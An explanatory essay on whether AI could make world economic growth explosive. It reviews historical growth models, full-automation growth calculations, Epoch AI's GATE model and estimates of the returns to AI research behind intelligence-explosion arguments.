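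Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to pre-1900 data and predicting the next century. The version with four curves predicted that output would rise 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. The industrial era had already begun by 1900, so the test shows that the models can extend an era that is under way but gives little evidence about whether they can predict a new one.

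### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that could have made growth speed up without sudden jumps. A larger population makes more discoveries. Ideas are nonrival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, so everyone can use a better plough design or a new crop. Farmers then produce more food, which supports more people, who make still more discoveries.

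Kremer assumed that population growth absorbed every gain in output, leaving income per person at subsistence level. Suppose 10 million people find enough ideas to support population growth of 0.04% a year. If each person is as inventive as before, a population of 100 million will find ten times as many ideas and grow by 0.4% a year. The growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so growth is hyperbolic. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that Kremer estimated a steeper relationship in population data up to 1960, where doubling the population went with a 2.3-fold increase in its growth rate.

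A well-known problem with such curves is that they reach infinity at a finite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of population data and found that the population would become infinite in November 2026. Instead, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) puts the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. It also finds that the population grew at a roughly constant percentage rate from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and only then began to accelerate, so a single hyperbolic curve doesn't describe the earliest period well either.

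### Roodman's model

Roodman applied the same idea to world output. Without its random element, the core of his model is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is greater than zero. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

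Roodman then added random shocks at every moment, to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so an early invention can bring later growth forward. Roodman ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BCE. In one of the twenty histories he plotted, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't done so by 5000 CE. When he started the model from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69.

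That tiny number depends on the equation being correct. Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, and he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion, but a collapse is also possible. When he added natural resources to a related model, output shot up, exhausted the resources and then crashed.

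The model fits some periods badly. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given year and compared its prediction with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break with the past. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been near the bottom of the predicted range.

Recent growth has fallen short of Roodman's fitted curve. Without random shocks, the curve's growth rate in any year is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, which gives 6.4% for 2019 and 8.6% for 2026. The IMF expects growth of only 3.1% in 2026. If the curve started from that rate and kept Roodman's value of B, output would become infinite in the mid-2080s instead of 2047.

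The writer Magnus Vinding considers this mismatch more serious than it looks on a chart of ten thousand years. The past few decades are a tiny part of such a chart, but they include the last two or three doublings of the world economy, and growth slowed over all of them. He thinks a curve in which growth peaked around 1960 and then gradually declined fits better. Vinding's curve and Roodman's nearly match for the distant past, so early data can't show which one to extend. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he accepts this one may be permanent.

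### Why the loop broke and how AI could restore it

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to extra people. In the twentieth century, this stopped happening in most of the world. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 but only 2.47 in 2015–20, even though the world had become much richer. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that as technology advanced, employers needed more skilled workers, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one.

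In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu argues that growth accelerated while societies used extra output to support more people, and stopped accelerating once they used it to make each person richer. The number of people looking for ideas then stopped depending on output, so growth settled at a rate linked to population growth, as in Charles Jones's semi-endogenous model.

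Roodman sees a difficulty with this explanation. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person stayed around 1.7% a year. Jones answers that more schooling and a rising share of people in research made up the difference. This is possible, but it means several changing influences happened to add up to a nearly constant rate for two centuries.

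Besiroglu thinks AI could restore Kremer's loop because people can buy more of it. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more AI systems, and if those systems can do research, they find ideas that raise output again. For AI to replace population growth in this loop, it has to substitute for people across a very wide range of work, including making more chips. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

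Vinding doubts that the change will be so abrupt. Machines already do most heavy lifting, calculation and precision manufacturing, and they have steadily taken over more tasks while growth has slowed. He expects this gradual process to continue. Besiroglu answers, as in his debate with Clancy, that general AI differs from machines built for single tasks. There has never been a general substitute for people, so the long-run data can support the loop between people and ideas but can't show that AI will be able to replace people in it.

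### What happened in England

England has unusually good records for the centuries in which modern growth began. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, used wages and population to estimate productivity there from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest equation is

wage = (1 − α) × A × (land ÷ workers)^α

Here A is productivity and α measures how strongly land limits production. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall. If α were 0.5, halving the population would raise wages by 41% with no improvement in technology.

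Between 1300 and 1450, plagues cut the English population in half, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By the 1630s, both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. Under the equation, only higher productivity can explain this.

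Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% per decade (0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% per decade (0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860. The sequence looks more like a series of steps than a smooth acceleration, but it doesn't refute Kremer, because the very slow growth that his population data imply for 1200 to 1500 also lies within the study's margin of error. Other methods give quite different histories. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850.

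The study also supports part of Kremer's loop, because it finds that higher incomes led to faster population growth. The response was slow, however. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. The loop could therefore operate over many centuries while wages stayed well above subsistence for generations.

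Much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from production depending less on land. Before steam power, people got most of their energy from wood, crops and animals, all of which needed land. Coal removed much of that need. After 1760, labour and capital grew rapidly, which should have made land scarce and raised rents sharply, but rents rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land had become much less important to production. When they leave this change out of their model, they find a much larger jump in productivity around 1810.

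The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* compares land in 1800 with labour today. On this reading, innovation had been building up in English towns for two centuries but could do little for total growth until steam power removed the limit set by land. AI could likewise remove the limit set by human labour. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, the Industrial Revolution would be an economy escaping one of its weak links.

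The comparison has limits, some of which the post acknowledges. Labour has far more uses than farmland did, and its share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to make up most of the economy, and the whole chain of industries that supplies it, from chip factories to power stations, would have to need very few workers. According to the post, there seems to be no serious estimate of how much labour that chain uses now. Removing the limit set by land raised British growth to only a few per cent a year, far below the 30% that counts as explosive.

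### Doubts about the long-run pattern

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence and concluded that there is less reason to expect a growth explosion than people who rely on hyperbolic curves suppose. He considers it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, like water turning to steam. In the comments on the paper's forum version, he leans towards a messier alternative, in which growth before industrialization followed no simple curve but each era had a rough upper limit.

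Roodman conceded in the same discussion that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer little more than a verbal argument, and that growth may have risen in separate episodes, all of them now over. But he pointed out that Hanson's eras imply much the same future as a hyperbolic curve. If output doubles every two weeks in the next era, the era after that could arrive within months and be faster still. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky agrees that replacing smooth acceleration with separate eras would weaken the case for explosive growth only somewhat, though he sees no strong reason why new eras should follow a regular pattern.

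If productivity rises by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, its percentage growth will slowly decline rather than accelerate. In *Is Growth Additive*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared statistical models across countries and periods and found strong evidence for this additive pattern.

Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated but objects to how forecasters extend the pattern. They note that growth rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and infer that it could rise tenfold again, to 30%. But if growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning allows a future rate of 300%. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. Growth has risen by about 3 percentage points whichever of these starting rates is used, and no economy at the frontier has ever seen a rise of 30 points.

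Davidson replied with an imaginary debate in 1600. One economist says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so 3% is possible. Another, who would have been proved wrong, says that growth has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points and that doubling the economy in 25 years would be absurd. Davidson also suggested counting an ancient growth rate only if it lasted for several doublings of output, which would rule out arbitrarily low figures. But he accepted that the exact ratio is unreliable and no longer wanted to give it much weight. Jones still thought sustained growth of 30% very unlikely, but found a limited period of it, such as a decade, more plausible.

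## The view that full automation would make growth explosive

In the standard growth model, returns to capital diminish because an economy can build more machines but not more workers. Forecasts of explosive growth rest on one change to this model, full automation, in which machines can do every task in production and research at no more than the cost of human labour. The economy can then build more of everything it needs, so returns to capital no longer diminish.

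That keeps growth going, but doesn't by itself make it fast.

### Growth with machines alone

Suppose machines do all the work and technology stands still. Doubling the machines doubles output, so output per unit of capital stays constant. Dividing the earlier rule for capital by the amount of capital gives

growth rate = s × (Y ÷ K) − δ

If the economy invests 30% of its output, has capital worth three times its annual output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year, it grows by 0.30 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or 5% a year. Even if it invested all its output, it would grow by only 28% a year. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives the same rule without the term for wear.

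To grow 30% a year while investing 30% of its output, this economy would need each dollar of capital to produce about $1.17 a year instead of 33 cents. Whether full automation alone makes growth explosive therefore depends on how much a dollar spent on machine labour can produce.

### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, at 2023 chip prices, enough computing for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. They used the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and assumed that AI software could match the brain's efficiency.

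They put this worker into the production function from the first section, with exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. The average American worker produced $111,000 in 2019, using about $390,000 of capital. At the AI worker's price, the economy produces the most by spending 70% of its investment on AI workers and 30% on other capital, which gives each AI worker only about $6,400 of equipment. With that equipment, an AI worker produces about $32,000 a year, less than a third of the American's output. But the AI worker and its equipment together cost only $21,400, so each dollar invested produces about $1.51 a year.

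The table applies the same formula to other costs, with 20% of output invested and before subtracting wear.

| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth before wear |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $7.55 | 151% |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 30% |
| $115,000 | $0.36 | 7% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% |

The $150,000 row is for a brain that does ten times as many calculations, which is consistent with Carlsmith's higher estimates. The $115,000 row adds a robot costing $100,000, roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu report for an industrial spot-welding system. They left robots out of their main estimate because they expected robot prices to fall as production increased. Chip prices are also falling. When they wrote, the cost of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years. A tenfold fall in the cost of an AI worker raises growth about fivefold.

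In their main calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu treat wear as negligible, although they assume a chip lasts three years when estimating chip costs. If AI workers lose a third of their value each year and other capital loses 5%, the economy must invest about 36% of output to grow by 30%, instead of 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu do a similar check and point out that some East Asian countries have saved 40%. By their formula, if it took a little over three years on average to turn an investment decision into working equipment, growth would fall from 30% to about 19%. They regard this effect as small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would take their central case below the threshold for explosive growth.

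A larger population can double output without making anyone richer. If statisticians don't count AI workers' use of goods and services as consumption, GDP can grow explosively only if each person consumes far more, or if the economy keeps investing most of the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is harder without new technology, but they argue that most people are far poorer than the richest residents of their own countries, so output could grow a lot before anyone had to invent new things to buy.

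### Why better technology makes growth accelerate

With fixed technology, growth is at most steady. It accelerates if machines also do research, because each machine then produces more as the economy builds more of them.

In an economy where a fixed share of the machines does research, doubling the number of machines directly doubles output and also doubles research effort. With Erdil and Besiroglu's value of 0.32 for returns to research, the doubled effort eventually raises both technology and output per machine by about a quarter. Growth depends on output per machine, so the next doubling takes less time.

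The table starts with the economy that grew by 5% with fixed technology and assumes that technology responds to research without delay. The growth rates are continuous.

| Capital | Output per unit of capital | Growth of output | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 6.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 9.9% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 14% | 19 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 19% | 25 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 25% | 29 |
| 32 | 1.01 | 33% | 32 |

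Growth could therefore become explosive within a few decades even if the machines are expensive. In practice, the acceleration would be slower because research takes time.

The general condition is that the returns to all the inputs an economy can accumulate must add up to more than one. Erdil and Besiroglu write it as

r + d > 1

where r is the returns to research and d measures how output responds to more machines with technology fixed. If doubling the machines doubles output, d is one. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as d is above 0.68. The remaining 0.32 leaves room for inputs such as land that nobody can build more of. If d were only 0.6, doubling the machines would raise output by a factor of 1.89 even after the better technology, and growth would gradually slow.

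### How much has to be automated

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of explosion in growth models: Type I, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given date, and Type II, in which output becomes infinite by a definite date. Trammell and Korinek point out that a real economy could follow either path only until something like land or energy ran short.

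Automating the production of goods leads to Type I if technology keeps improving at a constant rate for other reasons. In the first example, if technology improves by 1.4% a year, growth starts at 6.4%. It reaches 16.4% after 50 years, when technology has doubled, and 30% after almost 90 years. Type II requires a feedback loop in which output is spent on machines that improve technology.

Aghion and colleagues show that this loop doesn't always need full automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, and a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, their condition for a Type II explosion is

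h ÷ ((1 − g) × β) > 1

Here g is the share of goods production that machines do, h is the share of research they do, and β is the measure from the first section of how quickly ideas become harder to find. (Trammell later found a mistake in the proof and supplied a correct one.)

Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy. If machines do 30% of the work in both goods production and research, the left side of the inequality is only 0.14. If automation advances equally in both, it has to pass 75% before growth explodes. If machines do all the research, they still have to do more than two thirds of goods production, which is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68. With ideas getting harder to find at this rate, automating research alone isn't enough to make growth explode, because too little of the resulting output would depend on inputs the economy can expand.

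The condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, as most of the evidence on capital and labour suggests, growth explodes in Aghion and colleagues' model only if machines do every task, because any task left to people eventually limits growth. If it is above one, growth explodes under fairly general conditions without further automation, because researchers are no longer essential.

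Trammell and Korinek apply the same distinction to capital and labour. When the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, a fixed workforce caps output, as the slower task did in the first section's example. With an elasticity of 2, one unit of labour and 100 units of capital produce 121 units of output, and each further unit of capital adds at least one more. Saving can then keep the economy growing even if technology doesn't improve.

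Aghion and colleagues also give three reasons why full automation might not lead to an explosion. First, the best ideas may run out, in which case AI would be better at finding ideas but have fewer left to find. Second, some essential processes may be close to physical limits. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations became only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. Third, if AI replaces each invention almost as soon as it appears, a company has little to gain from funding whatever part of research still needs people.

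### The two reports behind the current debate

Estimates of this effect predate the present AI boom. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by Hanson in which output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence spreads and by around 40% afterwards, about as fast as computing capacity was improving. Most later work responds to Davidson's 2021 report or to Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review.

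Davidson was checking for Open Philanthropy whether economics ruled out a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She had given a probability of about 80% that by 2100 AI would raise world growth to 20 to 30% a year. Davidson found three arguments that advanced AI could make growth explosive. Two come from long-run history: AI could restore the loop between output and ideas, and the recent record of steady growth is too short to rule out another acceleration. The third is that models designed for the steady growth of the past century also usually predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour.

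He also looked for economists who disagreed. In the most recent long-range survey he found, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson didn't consider this decisive, because the organisers had shown the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century and hadn't asked about AI or explosive growth, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. He concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible this century. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

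Erdil and Besiroglu went through nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains are too large for every country to hold back for decades | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Use of land and energy could grow about 100-fold or more | 10–33% |
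| Automation will be slow | It should take at most 30 to 40 years, and the last tasks add most | 10–33% |
| AI will be too unreliable or hard to control | This would have to keep people in a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Official GDP estimates show little consistent bias | 10–33% |
| Research will be harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could be enough without better technology | 1–10% |
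| People will prefer human services | Output could still grow enormously elsewhere | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions didn't raise growth | None of them made labour something an economy could build | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | Production is still far from them | 1–10% |

On regulation, they cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This shows how hard it is for one country to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when governments restrict how businesses at home use it.

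The reply on land is weaker than it looks. Erdil and Besiroglu say the available land would permit a 100-fold increase in output over 20 years, but that averages 26% a year. Growth would reach 30% only if it were uneven or the increase took less than about 18 years. From history, they also estimated a 40% chance that some new shortage would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They lowered this estimate because they couldn't identify an input that would run out soon enough.

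They are also inconsistent about partial automation. When discussing AI that is hard to control, they say growth might well not become explosive if people still had to do 25% of tasks and the elasticity was a third. When discussing human services, they use the same two numbers and conclude that growth could become explosive. By their formula, output rises eightfold in both cases, which means annual growth of 30% if the rise takes eight years and 11% if it takes 20. The disagreement is about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

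Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks, and thought a probability below 20% unreasonable. Their table alone would support a lower number than even odds. If the objections were independent and each had a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none of them held would be about 24%. Using the lowest probability for every objection raises that only to 57%. They answer that the objections aren't independent. If AI is clever enough to get around one shortage, it can probably get around others, and several of the objections matter only if the elasticity is low. This is reasonable, but their final estimate then depends on a judgement about how strongly the objections overlap, which they don't quantify. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review for general readers, puts the odds at "perhaps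 slightly better than even".

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The 2023 calculations compare an economy before and after AI can do the work. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the years in between. It combines models of how computing power improves AI, how better AI takes over tasks, and how the economy grows when investors decide how much to spend and rapid expansion costs extra. Investment pays for more and better chips and better software. AI can then do more tasks, and there can be more digital workers, which raises output and pays for further investment.

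Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected weak links to hold growth back for longer.

These rates can't last unless automation continues. GATE's standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. By the weak-links formula, making 30% of tasks free at that elasticity raises output about 2.5-fold if all workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in five years. High growth at partial automation therefore reflects how quickly further tasks are automated in GATE.

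Epoch AI added three optional settings to slow growth in the model. In one, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less. In another, investors don't know whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers whose jobs AI takes over can't move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

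GATE's predictions for particular years are much less credible. The standard settings give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Adding the settings for developers' incentives and investors' uncertainty lowers the share of output only to about 15%.

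Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, since AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. They also say investors may be considering something the model leaves out, such as future taxes, regulation or the difficulty of automating physical work. The mismatch also affects the growth results, because investment is one of the main reasons the model's growth is so fast. GATE also leaves out robots, the time new technology takes to spread and companies' power over prices. It leaves out two things that could make growth faster as well: growth in total factor productivity, and AI software rapidly improving itself without a matching boom in the whole economy.

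### Automation that depends on data

GATE treats computing power as the main requirement for automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) starts instead from the data AI needs to learn each task, such as recorded customer calls or a law firm's past cases. Businesses produce this data as they work. Better data makes machines more productive at a task, though each addition to the data helps less than the last. Businesses switch to machines once they become cheaper than people for that task.

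If capital is fixed, automation in this model can start quickly but always becomes slow. Where machines eventually take over every task, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. For example, if the share halves between year 1 and year 10, it doesn't halve again until year 100. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but businesses get more from using their limited capital elsewhere.

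The result reverses when businesses can build more capital. More machines produce more data, and better data make every machine more productive, so it is profitable to build more machines. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can then become infinite, and automation complete, by some finite date. This holds even if the elasticity between tasks is below one, the returns to data fall steeply and machines wear out quickly. The proof extends Trammell and Korinek's condition, because capital and labour may be poor substitutes at first but become good ones as machines take over more tasks.

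The proof assumes that data never lose their value, that all businesses share them, that a machine can learn any task with enough data, and that tasks are alike. Farboodi and colleagues separately examine a problem that can arise when tasks differ. If software businesses, for instance, produce data that mainly help software, they can keep attracting capital and delay automation in the rest of the economy. The theorem also establishes only that there is a date, which could be ten years or several centuries away.

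### Models outside the range where economists tested them

All these results depend on the assumption that machines could do nearly everything, including building more machines, and none of them is evidence that AI will reach that point. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that predicting explosive growth means using economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them, so they advise against high confidence that it will or won't happen.

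The models extrapolate far beyond the data they were fitted to. The figure of $1.51 a year for each dollar of capital comes from applying a formula fitted to an economy with $390,000 of capital per worker to one with $6,400, and from assuming that software can match the brain. Data on what existing factories and power stations cost and produce would give a more direct estimate. The value of 0.32 for returns to research has a similar problem, because it comes from human researchers in an economy where technology improved by a per cent or two a year. If output doubled every two or three years, extra research would have to improve technology within months for growth to keep accelerating, but some experiments take longer than that however many machines work on them.

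## The view that AI research will feed on itself

Some researchers think very fast change could begin once AI masters AI research, even if machines can't yet do nearly every other job. They expect progress to speed up first inside a few AI companies. The rest of the economy would follow once the improved systems could solve the remaining problems, such as building capable robots.

### From I. J. Good to AI 2027

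The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, imagining a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on repetition, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that writers have coined many names for the process and dropped most of them, but "intelligence explosion" has lasted.

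Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In a 2008 essay with that title, he argued that people have always used old inventions to make new ones, but the human brain stayed much the same throughout. An AI could improve the very thing that does the inventing. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to fizzle out or to accelerate violently, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. (Whether a single project could then outgrow the rest of the world is a separate dispute.)

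Later writers added numbers to the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, compares the growth of human research effort, which is less than 5% a year, with the growth of AI's cognitive work, which is more than 500 times as fast. If people do 100 units of research a year, AI does 1, and AI's contribution grows tenfold annually, total research rises from 101 units to 110, then 200, then 1,100. AI adds little in the first year, but three years later it does ten times as much research as people. The essay concludes that growth of this kind could fit a century of technical progress into less than ten years.

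*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes the process month by month. In its takeoff forecast, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027, which makes AI research about five times as fast. They then become better than the best researchers, including at choosing which experiments to run, and reach general superintelligence by December. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is more cautious, giving a 60% chance that once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of progress at the current pace will happen within one year.

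Advocates don't claim that everything will be automated at once. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes one version of their argument, in which robotics may take longer and regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. In this version, automating AI research is still "enough", because millions of automated engineers would solve the remaining problems.

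### The condition for acceleration

The usual model applies the idea production function from the first section to AI software. With a and b in place of λ and β, it is

growth rate of S = R^a ÷ S^b

S is the level of software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given computer, and R is research effort. The exponent a measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and b measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

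If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a−b), so progress accelerates if the returns to research, a ÷ b, are greater than one.

If b = 1 and a = 1.2, each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years and the third 0.76. The total time approaches 7.7 years as the number of doublings increases, so the formula gives infinite software by then. If a = 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

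| a (with b = 1) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for all doublings (first doubling = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | No limit |
| 1 | The same | No limit |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | 21 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 7.7 |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 2.2 |

Yudkowsky was right that steady growth needs an exact balance in this equation. But near that balance, growth speeds up or slows down only gradually. At a = 1.07, software grows about a thousandfold over ten doublings, while its growth rate rises only 1.6-fold.

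Ord calls the result of this model an efficiency explosion, because it makes AI labour cheaper without making any system more intelligent. He considers it a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. He also shows that software can improve faster than exponentially and still be finite at every date, for example if the level of software, S, grows at a rate proportional to S × log S.

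### Measuring the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, compares the rate of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress took far more research than before. This is one of the main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict one.

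But progress can become harder and still accelerate. For computer chips, Jones's estimate of about 0.2 for β implies returns to research of about five, far above the threshold. Chip progress still wasn't explosive, because people designed the chips and a better chip doesn't create more engineers. For American productivity as a whole, returns are only about 0.32, so progress would slow down if the entire economy's technology improved the way AI research does in the simple model.

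Researchers estimate returns to AI software research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple each year, returns are one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with those of Davidson and Houlden; Daniel Eth and Davidson; Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill; and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

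| Study | Area of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |

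Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take Ho and Whitfill's estimates as evidence that acceleration is possible. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

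That date depends heavily on the returns. In the simple equation with b = 1, if software efficiency starts out tripling each year, a tenfold speed-up takes eleven months with returns of 1.9, about four years with returns of 1.2 and almost twelve years with returns of 1.07. All three count as an intelligence explosion, but only the first resembles the scenario in *AI 2027*.

The estimates also share a weakness. AI companies were buying many more chips while they were hiring more researchers, so some of the progress may have come from the chips.

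### Computing power, data and time

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and only 10% went to final training runs. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, each will have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

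Whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power with thought. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily the companies switched between researchers and computing as their relative cost changed. The two versions of its model give opposite answers. In one, researchers and computing are good substitutes, so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so researchers and computing are needed in nearly fixed proportions and extra researchers achieve very little without extra chips.

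Chan and colleagues think the existing data isn't enough to decide between them. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a model thousands of times larger. But researchers can already use very small models to predict some results for large ones, and better research might improve those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which an AI company gives randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. They admit this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers instead.

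A related problem is that much of the benefit of better software may depend on the scale of training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations, then estimated how much compute each innovation would save in a very large model. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and only the remaining factor of about 2.6 would have helped models of any size. If future innovations follow this pattern, companies will need ever larger training runs to benefit from better software. The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives an extreme example, in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute, so progress eventually stops once compute stops growing.

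Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to become too small after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI systems now learn mathematics and programming partly by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research has many problems that can be checked this way, but in fields such as biology, checking an answer may take months.

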